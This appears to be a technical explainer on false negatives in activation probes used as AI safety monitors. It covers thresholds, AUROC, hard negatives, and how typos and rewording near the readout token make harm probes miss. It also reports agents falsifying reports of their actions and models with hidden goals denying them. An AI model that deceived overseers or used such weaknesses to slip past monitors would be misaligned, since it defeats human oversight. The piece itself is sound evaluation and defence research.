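# When concept probes miss: false negatives under paraphrase, translation, encoding and obfuscation

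## What a concept probe reads and what counts as a miss

A concept probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activations to predict whether some concept, such as harmful intent or deception, is present. Developers and auditors use probes as monitors. Probes add little computation because they reuse activations the model already produces. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports that its findings informed probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini to detect misuse for cyberattacks.

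A probe can err by flagging a text that lacks the concept (a false alarm) or by failing to flag a text that contains it (a false negative, or miss). Misses are harder to notice in practice because no flag prompts anyone to review the text.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, the stream holds the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Some of those additions come from attention, which moves information from one token's stream to another's.

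An activation is the value of the residual stream for one token at one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models studied in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), each activation consists of 4,096 numbers. The model has 32 layers, so a 500-token text yields 16,000 activations, and whoever builds a probe has to choose which ones to read.

The readout position, the token whose activation a probe reads, matters because a token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) point out in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* that a representation of a whole request can therefore exist only from the request's last token onward. Many probes read the request's last token or one shortly after it. Others score every token and then pool the scores,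 for instance by averaging them.

### The linear probe

The simplest and most common design is the linear probe. It gives an activation *x* the score

score = *w* · *x* + *b*

and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. Here *w* is a vector of weights as long as *x*, *b* is a single number, and the dot product *w* · *x* multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The vector *w* picks out a direction in activation space, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it.

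A probe's score doesn't change when an activation moves perpendicular to the weight vector *w*. Suppose activations have two dimensions instead of 4,096, with *w* = (2, 1) and *b* = −3. The activation (2, 1) scores 4 + 1 − 3 = 2, and (3, −1) also scores 6 − 1 − 3 = 2, because the difference between them, (1, −2), is perpendicular to *w*. If the difference between harmful and harmless texts starts out parallel to *w* and then turns away by an angle θ without changing size, the gap between their scores shrinks to cos θ times its original size, which is 87% at 30 degrees and zero at 90.

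In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B simple statements, such as which country a city is in, and the same statements negated with "not". In one middle layer, the direction separating true from false plain statements was roughly perpendicular to the direction separating true from false negated ones. In later layers the two directions aligned. A probe trained only on plain statements in that middle layer would be of little use on negated ones.

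There are two usual ways to obtain *w*, and both start from examples with labels. Logistic regression converts each score *s* into a probability, 1/(1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>), and adjusts *w* and *b* until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible, normally with a penalty on large weights. The difference of means needs no fitting at all. One averages the activations of the examples that contain the concept (μ⁺), averages those of the examples that do not (μ⁻), and subtracts:

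*w* = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions from the same data. Marks and Tegmark describe a case where truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature varies along a second direction that is not at right angles to the first. Logistic regression tilts *w* to cancel the interference from the unrelated feature, which helps it sort the training examples but turns it away from the direction of truth. The difference of means does not make this adjustment. In their experiments, the two probes classified about equally well, but interventions along the difference of means changed the model's answers more.

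Which one detects better seems to depend on the concept. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found logistic regression better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations but worse at detecting sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim. With few examples, the two directions can be nearly identical. When Mishra and colleagues trained harm probes on 100 examples per class, the directions had a median cosine similarity of 0.999, where 1 means identical.

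Both methods find whatever separates the training examples, which may not be the concept itself. Tsatsos trained harm probes on one set of prompts and tested them on another that included benign requests that sound harmful. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of these benign requests, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm. A probe that relies on appearance is also likely to miss a harmful request that looks ordinary.

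### Misses, false positives and AUROC

Suppose a tester runs a probe on 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 50 (false positives) | 950 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful prompts the probe did not flag (20 of 100, or 20%). Recall is the share it did flag (80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flagged (50 of 1,000, or 5%).

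Overall accuracy can be high even when a probe misses many harmful prompts. The probe in the table is right on 1,030 of 1,100 prompts, or 94%, but a probe that never flagged anything would be right on 91% and miss every harmful prompt. A miss rate also means little without the false-positive rate, because lowering the threshold reduces misses at the expense of more false alarms.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in six of the nine possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.67. At a threshold of 0.5, the probe misses one of the three harmful prompts.

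Subtracting 0.5 from every score doesn't change their order, so the AUROC is still 0.67. But the highest score is now 0.4, and the probe misses all three positives. AUROC measures only the ordering of scores, as Bajwa and Poesio note. A high AUROC is therefore compatible with any miss rate at a fixed threshold, including 100%.

### A property of the text or a state of the model

Every count in the table requires ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of which cases contain the concept. The source of that knowledge depends on what the probe is meant to detect.

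The harmfulness of a request is a property of its text. A person can label "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?", two prompts from the XSTest benchmark that Tsatsos used, without knowing anything about the model that will receive them. Annotators may disagree about borderline requests, but the same labelled collection can be used for every model. A miss here is a harmful text that the probe does not flag.

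Other probes are meant to detect a state of the model itself, such as being about to refuse or asserting something it believes to be false. For these, the words alone may not settle the label. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known trait, in this case a hidden goal. Two such models denied having a goal that only one of them had, so one denial was a lie and the other was honest. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, and no annotator could have told the lie from the honest answer by reading them. The researchers could label the answers because they knew how each model had been trained. Their probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995.

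Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that a model believes a statement. The context may contain clear support for it, such as the output of a tool the model has just used. The model may assert the statement once the tester removes any pressure to deny it. Or the tester may know that the model's training instilled the belief. In the first case, a labeller can tell from the transcript whether a contradiction is a knowing falsehood, and labelling is about as easy as it is for harmful requests. The other two require experiments on the model or knowledge of its history.

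Even then the label can be wrong. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve something. Labeling an example requires claims about the model's beliefs and goals, and they argue that researchers currently lack examples where such claims are secure. A model that plays a deceptive character on instruction may just be following the instruction. A prompt may also change what the model treats as true, so that an answer contradicting its earlier ones is honest in that context.

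The examples labelled deceptive in the training data of Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe may not involve any intention to deceive. Each pair contains the same unfinished sentence, for example about the planet Pluto, after a system prompt that describes the assistant as honest in one version and deceptive in the other. The probe reads only the unfinished sentence, so it cannot pick up the label from the words it reads. But it is unsettled whether the instruction makes the model intend to deceive or only play a role. If a probe for genuine deception did not fire on such an example, a tester would record a miss even though there may have been no deception to detect.

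### Harmfulness and refusal

A probe's builder can mistake a state of the model for a property of the text, because the two often occur together. Chat models refuse most plainly harmful requests, so a probe that detects that the model is about to refuse will look like a good detector of harm. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by examining harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

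The study used three chat models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. It read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed string that follows the instruction and opens the model's reply. At each position, it computed one average activation for refused harmful requests and another for accepted harmless ones, then checked which average was closer to the activations for accepted harmful and refused harmless requests. Accepted harmful requests were mostly closer to the refused harmful average at the end of the instruction, but closer to the accepted harmless average at the end of the template. Refused harmless requests showed the reverse pattern. Removing the template tokens also lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests from 96% to 59%.

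The difference of means at the first position gives a harmfulness direction, and the difference at the second gives a refusal direction. On Llama 2 the two were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1. Zhao and colleagues then tested whether they have different effects by steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it runs. After each harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction pushed Qwen2's answers from "No" towards "Certainly", so it changed the model's judgment of the request. Adding the refusal direction generally left the answers at "No", because it mostly strengthened a tendency to say no.

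A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, so compliance is poor evidence that the model failed to represent the harm. Llama 2's harmfulness score stayed positive for many of the harmful requests it accepted. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on up to 400 examples to comply with harmful requests, it began complying, but its harmfulness scores hardly changed. However, persuasive wording sometimes did lower the harmfulness score.

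Mishra and colleagues repeated the comparison on 15 models. They treat a probe's score as a mixture,

score = *a* · judgment + *b* · plan + noise,

where the judgment concerns the request and the plan is the model's tendency to refuse it. To estimate which part dominates, they compared harmful requests that other models refused equally often, and asked whether the score was higher for those that the model under study refused. At the end of the instruction this was so in 59% of pairs, not far above chance; at the end of the template it was 76%. That supports the split. It does not make the instruction-end score a dependable detector, and in the same study that score ranked harmful requests much less well once they had been reworded.

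The size of *b* matters a great deal for misses, because any wording that makes the model less inclined to refuse also lowers a score that depends on the plan. Such a probe tends to miss the requests that the model is willing to answer, which are the ones a monitor is meant to catch.

### Four causes of a miss

Every miss appears in a table of results as a true case with a score at or below the threshold. At least four different faults can cause a miss, and telling them apart requires further tests.

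1. The model never represents the concept, a possibility that *Unread or Unenforced* (2026) raises for safety classifiers given encoded requests that they may be unable to read.
2. The model represents the concept along a direction other than *w*, as LLaMA-2-13B did with negated statements in the experiments of Marks and Tegmark.
3. The concept still raises the score, but scores as a whole have shifted down and true cases fall below the threshold, a pattern consistent with what Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found for harmful prompts in languages with little training data.
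4. Pooling dilutes the signal, so that a few high-scoring tokens disappear in the average over a long text, a problem that Kramár and colleagues designed new probes to avoid.

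## Setting the threshold and measuring the miss rate

Each of these faults needs a different repair, but a tester first has to know how often the probe misses at the threshold its operator will use. The test has five steps:

1. Fix a tolerable false-positive rate.
2. Set the threshold on harmless texts so that the probe keeps to that rate.
3. Apply the same meaning-preserving change, such as a paraphrase or a translation, to matched harmful and harmless texts.
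4. Check that the changed texts still mean the same thing.
5. Report recall on the changed harmful texts, and the false-positive rate on the changed harmless ones, without moving the threshold.

### Fixing the false-positive rate

The tolerable false-positive rate depends mostly on how much harmless traffic there is. Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests a day and 100 harmful ones. A probe with a false-positive rate of 1% and a recall of 80% would raise 10,000 false flags and 80 correct ones a day, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct.

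Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic and 5 for misses. One extra percentage point of these false positives therefore counted as much as ten extra points of misses. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts in the test data. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 26% of attacks that developed over several conversation turns.

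The false alarm rate must also be defined as either per score or per task. A monitor may score the same task many times, for example at every turn of a conversation, and each score is another chance of a false alarm. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if each score has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a harmless task produces ten independent scores, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. An operator who reviews whole tasks should therefore set the threshold using the highest score from each harmless task.

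### Setting the threshold on harmless texts

To set a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate on 1,000 harmless texts, a tester sorts their scores and puts the threshold between the tenth and eleventh highest. This needs no harmful examples, because the false-positive rate depends only on harmless scores. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the same fact to reset thresholds after a model changes.

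The threshold depends on only a few texts, so a small sample can put it in the wrong place. Suppose the tester uses the highest of *m* independent harmless scores as the threshold. The probability that more than a share α of future harmless texts will exceed it is (1 − α)<sup>*m*</sup>. Keeping that probability below 5% requires 59 harmless texts for a false-positive rate of 5%, and 299 for a rate of 1%. One of Gao's experiments, on an agent that operates a web browser, had only 23 independent harmless cases. Even a false-positive rate of 10% requires 29, so Gao set no threshold for it.

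A threshold that works on one kind of harmless text can fail on another. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, fitted probes for rule violations in 20 domains and tested each one on the other 19. The probes ranked examples almost as well in other domains as in their own, with an average AUROC of 0.943 compared with 0.952. But a threshold that gave 5% false positives in a probe's own domain gave 26% to 31% in the worst pairings, and recall fell as low as 25%.

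Changes in harmless traffic can cause misses too. If harmless scores fall, the old threshold becomes stricter than the false-positive budget requires. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, studied a detector that reads a model's attention patterns. A threshold set on one collection of harmless prompts caught 3% of the harmful prompts in another collection, while the best available threshold would have caught 25%. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests for such failures by keeping the detector and threshold fixed and comparing the false-positive rate on a second harmless collection with the intended rate.

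### Changing the texts and checking their meaning

A tester who changes only the harmful texts may be measuring whether the probe detects the change. When Luo and colleagues applied simple encodings to only the harmful prompts, their detector had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. A statistic computed from the characters alone, with no language model, scored at least 0.997 on the same comparison. When they encoded both classes, the detector's AUROC fell to chance, at 0.50 to 0.52. Testers need to apply every kind of change to both classes, and with encoded texts they also need to control for length and the choice of items.

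Changing a request may also remove the harm. A vague paraphrase of a request for a working exploit could be a harmless question, and a probe that doesn't flag it has made no error. When Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful prompts as stories, they checked for this by using an automated rater to confirm that the monitored model's response to each rewritten prompt was harmful. A harmful response is good evidence that the prompt is still harmful, but this check can discard harmful prompts that the model declines to answer. Human readers who compare the original and rewritten prompts without seeing the probe's scores can keep those prompts in the test.

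The report should give counts, with a separate row for each kind of change. It also helps to separate the requests that the model answered from those it refused. Luo and colleagues set a threshold at a nominal 5% false-positive rate and tested it on 100 disguised harmful requests. Their detector caught 31 of the 73 that failed to get a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 4 of the 27 that succeeded. Overall recall was therefore 35%, while recall on the successful requests was only about 15%.

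### How a high AUROC can hide misses

AUROC equals the average recall over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. An operator who tolerates at most 2% false positives uses only the part of that range from 0 to 2%. A probe that missed every positive at false-positive rates below 2% and caught every positive at higher rates would still have an AUROC of 0.98.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, report a result close to this extreme. They gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated applications, such as returning a purchase, and put them under pressure, for example with a notice that conflicted with the user's request. A language model then compared each agent's reports with the record of what it had done. The researchers replayed the transcripts through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe on its activations to detect falsification, meaning an explicit false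 claim that the record contradicts. The test set had 37 transcripts with falsification and 295 without. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, and its recall depended heavily on the threshold:

| False-positive rate | Recall | Transcripts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 7 of 37 |
| 2% | 56.8% | 21 of 37 |
| 5% | 100% | 37 of 37 |

These figures somewhat overstate the probe's performance, because Zhang and colleagues counted recall per transcript but false positives per turn. Transcripts in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a rate of 2% per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 28% of harmless 16-turn transcripts. False alarms probably cluster in certain transcripts, which would lower that figure, but the rate per transcript would still exceed 2% unless the clustering were extreme.

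Gao found a larger gap in a test of whether an agent would follow instructions planted in a tool's output. A probe on averaged activations had an AUROC of 0.922 over individual attempts, but at the threshold meant to give 5% false positives, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. In another test, on high-stakes inputs, a monitor that combined activations with text features had an AUROC of 0.957 and a recall of 64%.

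Choosing between probes by AUROC can therefore lead to the wrong choice. When Gao trained a probe to do well specifically at false-positive rates up to 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting its recall rose from 77.8% to 81.1% and it raised fewer false alarms. The result was exploratory, and a version aimed at the 5% setting did worse than the original. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) also suggests that recall at a low false-positive rate, such as 1%, may matter more than AUROC for high-stakes monitoring.

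### A worked example of two shifts

Suppose harmless and harmful scores are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their means are 0 and 4 respectively. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless texts. It lies 1.67 standard deviations below the harmful mean, so the probe misses about 5% of harmful texts. A random harmful score minus a random harmless one has mean 4 and standard deviation √2, so it is positive 99.8% of the time, which gives an AUROC of 0.998.

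If a paraphrase lowers every score by 1, the harmful mean falls to 3 and the probe misses 25% of harmful texts at the old threshold. The class means are still 4 apart, so the AUROC is still 0.998. Lowering the threshold to 1.33 restores the old recall and false-positive rate.

Suppose instead that the paraphrase leaves harmless scores unchanged and lowers the mean harmful score from 4 to 2. The probe now misses 63% of harmful texts, and the AUROC is 0.92. To restore the old recall, the tester would have to lower the threshold to 0.33, and the probe would then flag 37% of harmless texts.

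| | AUROC | Misses at 2.33 | False positives at 2.33 | False positives at the old recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 0.998 | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| All scores fall by 1 | 0.998 | 25% | 0.04% | 1% |
| Only harmful scores fall, by 2 | 0.92 | 63% | 1% | 37% |

The false-positive rate at the old threshold distinguishes the two shifts. When all scores fall, false alarms almost disappear, and an operator can notice this without any harmful examples. The rate stays at 1% when only harmful scores fall, so the operator can't detect that shift from false positives.

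Real shifts may mix the two, and the spread of the scores may also change. Setting the threshold at a fixed percentile of the new harmless scores accounts for changes in their mean and spread, but it cannot restore separation that the probe has lost.

### Finding the cause of a miss

Three further tests on the changed texts help to tell the causes apart.

| Test | Result | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
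| Reset the threshold on the changed harmless texts | Recall recovers | Scores as a whole have shifted |
| Refit the probe on some changed texts and test it on others | Recall recovers only after refitting | The concept lies along a different direction |
| Compare the scores of individual tokens | Some tokens in harmful texts still score far above those in harmless texts | Pooling dilutes the signal |

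The first test, which takes the least work, is to reset the threshold to give the original false-positive rate and measure recall again. In the example, this fully restores recall after the first shift but does not improve it after the second.

Resetting a threshold can restore accuracy even when the probe is little better than always giving the same answer. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On seven test sets with few "ready" cases, the old threshold was 23 percentage points less accurate than the best possible one. Resetting it with eight labelled videos closed 93% of that gap. But even the best threshold was at most 2.8 points more accurate than always answering "not ready", because the probe's AUROC was only 0.65 to 0.76. A tester should therefore check recall and false positives separately after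 moving a threshold.

Refitting the probe on the changed texts tests whether the concept's direction has changed. If the direction had turned by 60 degrees, the gap in scores would halve, from 4 to 2 in the example, and the refitted probe could restore it. All versions of a request must go into the same set, either training or test, because otherwise the probe may recognise requests it has already seen.

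A refitted probe may succeed by using surface cues such as vocabulary, even if the model no longer represents harm. One control is to train a simple classifier on the words alone, with the same labels and data split. If it does nearly as well as the probe, the probe's success is weak evidence that the model still represents harm. Another control is to test the refitted probe on texts from a different source.

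If refitting fails, the model may not represent the concept in the changed texts. Alternatively, the probe may be reading the wrong layer or token, or the concept may no longer lie along any single direction. A tester can try other layers, other tokens and non-linear probes before concluding that the concept is absent.

Token scores matter when the probe pools over a text. If 10 tokens in a 1,000-token text score 5 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.05, far below any useful threshold, even though the probe responded strongly at the harmful words. The highest token score has to be compared with the highest scores from harmless texts of similar length, because the highest of 1,000 harmless scores will usually be well above the highest of 50.

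### Hard negatives and *The Entanglement Wall*

The shifts described so far lower the scores of harmful examples. High scores on harmless examples can also cause misses, because they push the threshold up. Researchers usually test for this with hard negatives, which are harmless examples written to resemble harmful ones in topic and wording. Kramár and colleagues' hard negatives include requests to explain past security incidents, which cybersecurity experts wrote or selected.

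Suppose that in the worked example, ordinary harmless texts score 0 on average, hard negatives 3 and harmful texts 4, all with a standard deviation of 1. At the threshold of 2.33, the probe flags 75% of the hard negatives. Raising the threshold to 5.33 would reduce that to 1%, but the probe would then miss 91% of harmful texts. No threshold keeps both error rates low, because the scores of hard negatives and harmful texts overlap.

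Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, measured this overlap with 450 matched pairs of requests in four collections, the main one containing 70 pairs. Both requests in a pair concern the same topic and have a similar form, but one asks for a harmful action and the other for legitimate work, such as analysing or moderating the same material. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair.

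Schwarz trained probes for five models on 100 plainly harmful requests and 100 ordinary instructions. Unlike the procedure above, Schwarz's method set each threshold on harmful examples, at the score that 95% of a second set of 100 harmful requests exceeded. The difference-of-means probes had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 on a broad test with 320 harmful and 250 harmless requests, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the 70 pairs.

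The table gives the number of requests that two kinds of probe flagged in the 70 pairs, at unchanged thresholds:

| Model | Difference of means: harmful | Difference of means: harmless | Logistic regression: harmful | Logistic regression: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 69 | 37 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 69 | 69 | 44 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66 | 57 | 35 | 1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 70 | 68 | 47 | 5 |
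| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66 | 48 | 30 | 2 |

The difference-of-means probes caught nearly all the harmful requests but also flagged most of the harmless ones. With thresholds set for a 5% miss rate, logistic regression missed 5% to 8% of harmful requests on the broad test and 33% to 57% on the matched pairs. Two kinds of non-linear probe missed 43% to 80%.

Moving the threshold helped only partly. Schwarz chose a new threshold for each probe using some of the matched pairs and tested it on the rest. The average of the miss rate and the false-positive rate was still 23% to 33% for difference-of-means probes and 16% to 30% for logistic regression probes, compared with 50% for guessing.

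The difference-of-means probes ranked the harmful request above its harmless twin in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs. That wasn't enough, because a single threshold has to work for every topic, and a harmless request about one topic can outscore a harmful request about another.

These problems did not appear on the broad test. At the same thresholds, the difference-of-means probes flagged at most 3 of its 250 harmless requests, even though those came from XSTest and sound harmful. Schwarz also trained classifiers on only the frequencies of words or of short character sequences. They had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the broad test but only 0.535 and 0.567 on the matched pairs. Vocabulary alone was nearly enough to separate harmful from harmless requests on the broad test, so a high score there is weak evidence that a probe detects harmful intent.

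Refitting on the matched pairs raised AUROC to between 0.980 and 0.995 on the three models Schwarz tested. But a classifier using only word frequencies reached 0.955 with the same labels, so the labels could still be largely predicted from wording. The refitted activation probes kept AUROCs of 0.930 to 0.982 on two of the other collections, which suggests that they had learned more than patterns specific to one set of pairs.

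The overlap also depends on how the probe was built. Schwarz fitted another set of probes on 3,008 requests in 43 categories, using methods that account for how activations vary within each class. With thresholds set on separate data, these probes caught 61 to 68 of the 70 harmful requests and flagged 9 to 18 of the harmless ones. On the other three collections, their recall ranged from 56% to 91%. These probes also differed from the first set in training data, formatting and pooling, so it is unclear from the study which change helped.

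The pairs are synthetic, and one person labelled them. An automated judge agreed with 94% of the labels but rated the two requests as having the same form in only 72% of its comparisons. The false-positive rates therefore don't estimate the rate in ordinary traffic, where requests this close to harmful ones may be rare. Kramár and colleagues weighted errors on hard negatives at only 2, compared with 50 for ordinary traffic, and the probe they selected flagged 6.7% of short hard negatives. Reporting the two rates separately lets an operator choose the balance between them. A multilingual test needs hard negatives in every language it covers.

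### How many test cases are enough

A test with no misses only puts an upper limit on the miss rate. If the true miss rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *p* is 3% and *n* is 100, this is about 5%, so a tester who sees no misses can say with 95% confidence only that the miss rate is below about 3%. The 95% limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 trials without a miss.

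The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* caught all 37 cases at the 5% setting, but by the same arithmetic its true miss rate there could be as high as about 8%. At the 2% setting it caught 21 of 37, which gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of roughly 41% to 71%. The study clearly shows that recall drops at strict thresholds, but it gives only a rough estimate of the size of the drop.

These calculations assume independent trials. Five paraphrases of each of 20 requests make 100 texts, but a probe that misses one version of a request will probably miss others, so the effective sample may be closer to 20 than to 100. Luo and colleagues calculated that 23 experimental results built from the same pool of 200 requests carried about as much information as 2.5 independent ones. Adding new requests to a test usually provides more information than adding more versions of existing ones.

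Matched texts help show whether a change made the probe worse. Suppose the probe catches 70 of 100 requests in their original wording and 62 after a paraphrase. If 8 requests went from caught to missed and none went the other way, the paraphrase very probably caused the loss. If 23 went from caught to missed and 15 from missed to caught, the net loss is the same but could easily be due to chance. The report should therefore include the number of requests that crossed the threshold in each direction.

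## Testing on typing errors, paraphrase and changes of wording

A typing error rarely changes what a message means. If a probe detects a harmful request but misses the same request with a misplaced letter, the miss is almost certainly the probe's error. Paraphrases are harder to judge, because rewording can weaken a request or change what the user is asking for.

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured how ordinary typing errors affect activations and the probes that read them. All three work at Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, so they have a commercial interest in such detectors. They cite an estimate that more than 40% of real inputs to language models contain typos or grammatical errors.

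### How a typo changes activations

David and colleagues took 100 prompts of 100 to 300 words and replaced single letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. They used only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged, so every token in the mistyped prompt had a counterpart in the original. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, the activations at the mistyped token and its counterpart pointed 43 to 56 degrees apart on average, depending on the model and layer. The typos hardly changed the length of the activations.

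An activation of length *R* that turns by an angle θ without changing length moves a distance of 2*R* sin(θ/2), which is 73% of its length at 43 degrees and 94% at 56 degrees. A linear probe's score can change by at most this distance times the length of the probe's weight vector *w*. The score changes less if the activation moves mostly perpendicular to *w*, so a large rotation doesn't always cause a miss.

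The rotation caused by a typo falls below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens. The tokens after the typo are unchanged, so it can influence their activations only through attention. On Llama, a typo ten tokens before the end of the user's turn rotated the activation at the end by 4.7 degrees. Replacing a final question mark, right next to the readout position, rotated the activation by 7.9 degrees when the replacement was a full stop and by 26.4 degrees when it was a slash. For comparison, two different prompts were 34.6 degrees apart at that position on average.

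In a short message, every typo is close to the end. When David and colleagues asked Llama for the capital of "Crance", it replied that they probably meant France and named Paris, but the typo had rotated the activation at the end of the message by 44 degrees.

### How a few errors cause misses

The main experiment used a linear probe that read one activation, in Llama's last layer at the last token of the user's turn. David and colleagues used 168,440 texts from 29 public datasets, training the probe on four fifths of the texts and testing it on the rest. About a third of the texts were malicious, including harmful requests, scams, attempts to talk a model out of its safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a text to take control of a model that reads it.

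David and colleagues then added a few errors (typos, a misplaced capital letter and changes in punctuation) to each test text, mostly near the end. On average they altered 3.3 characters.

| | Original texts | With typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.9925 |
| Recall at 5% false positives | 99.5% | 96.7% |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 97.4% | 85.4% |

At the 1% setting, the miss rate rose from 2.6% to 14.6%, while AUROC fell by only 0.0055.

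Resetting the threshold does not solve the problem. David and colleagues measured the recall of 85.4% after resetting the threshold to give 1% false positives on the mistyped harmless texts. The typing errors barely moved the median malicious score, but 5% of malicious texts lost at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some harmless scores rose, which pushed the reset threshold up. An operator who kept the old threshold would probably have missed fewer malicious texts, but had more than 1% false positives.

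A more complex classifier did not help either. A small neural network that read the same token lost 12.5 points of recall, about as much as the linear probe's 12.0. Probes that combined activations from the whole message lost at most half a point, so the loss depended mainly on which tokens the probe read.

To check that the errors had not changed the requests, David and colleagues used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to compare the three models' responses to 100 prompts with and without errors. It judged that the models had understood the same request in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of prompt. This suggests that Llama could still understand most of the malicious texts that the probe missed.

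### Reading a few tokens later

The effect of a typo fades over the next few tokens, so applying a probe to a later token can avoid most of it. No later tokens are available at the end of a message, so David and colleagues added about 30 tokens of fixed, neutral text and read the activation at the end of that text.

The added text must not affect the model's answer. As a language model processes text, it builds a key-value cache, which stores the intermediate results that later tokens need for attention. The monitoring system can process the extra tokens using this cache, take the probe's reading, and then delete everything those tokens added before the model answers.

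David and colleagues retrained the probe on clean texts at the new position. They compared this with a second repair, which kept the original position but trained the probe on texts with random combinations of typing errors. The table shows recall at a 1% false positive rate.

| Probe | Original texts | With typing errors | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 |
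| Trained on texts with errors | 97.5% | 93.8% | 3.7 |
| Reading after 30 added tokens | 99.3% | 98.7% | 0.6 |

Training on errors recovered about 70% of the lost recall, so much of the signal must still be present at the original position. But the developer has to guess which errors users will make. Reading from a later position avoids this guesswork and also improved recall on the original texts, perhaps because it reduces the influence of other irrelevant details near the end of the message.

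Distance explains only part of why the added text helped. When David and colleagues put the same text in a separate system message instead of adding it to the user's message, the remaining rotation was about half as large. The extra computation took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32. They tested the repair on one model and one layer, with one version of the added text.

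### Errors throughout a message

As a stress test, David and colleagues also put a typo in every second word. The original probe lost 6.9 points of recall, less than it had lost from a few errors near the end. The probes that combined activations from the whole message were barely affected by those few errors, but in this test they lost between 3.8 and 16.8 points, depending on how they combined the activations.

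Errors spread through a message are harder to deal with because no token is far from an error. Their effects also add up. After two typos, the change in later activations was about 1.6 to 2 times as large as after one. A probe that gives every token equal weight averages over activations that are nearly all affected. Reading the probe after added text might still help, since the readout position would be about 30 tokens from the last typo, but attention could carry the combined effect of many errors that far. David and colleagues tested this fix only on errors near the end of the message.

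With this many errors, the models' behaviour changed too. Claude judged only 50% to 76% of the responses to be substantively the same as before, compared with 82% to 96% when there were few errors. Across both tests, the models switched between refusing and complying on 27 of 294 malicious prompts, mostly in the heavily mistyped versions. In 15 of those 27 cases, they switched from refusing to complying. A tester who uses such texts should record how the model responds, because some of the lost recall may reflect a change in how the model understands the request.

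### Unfamiliar datasets

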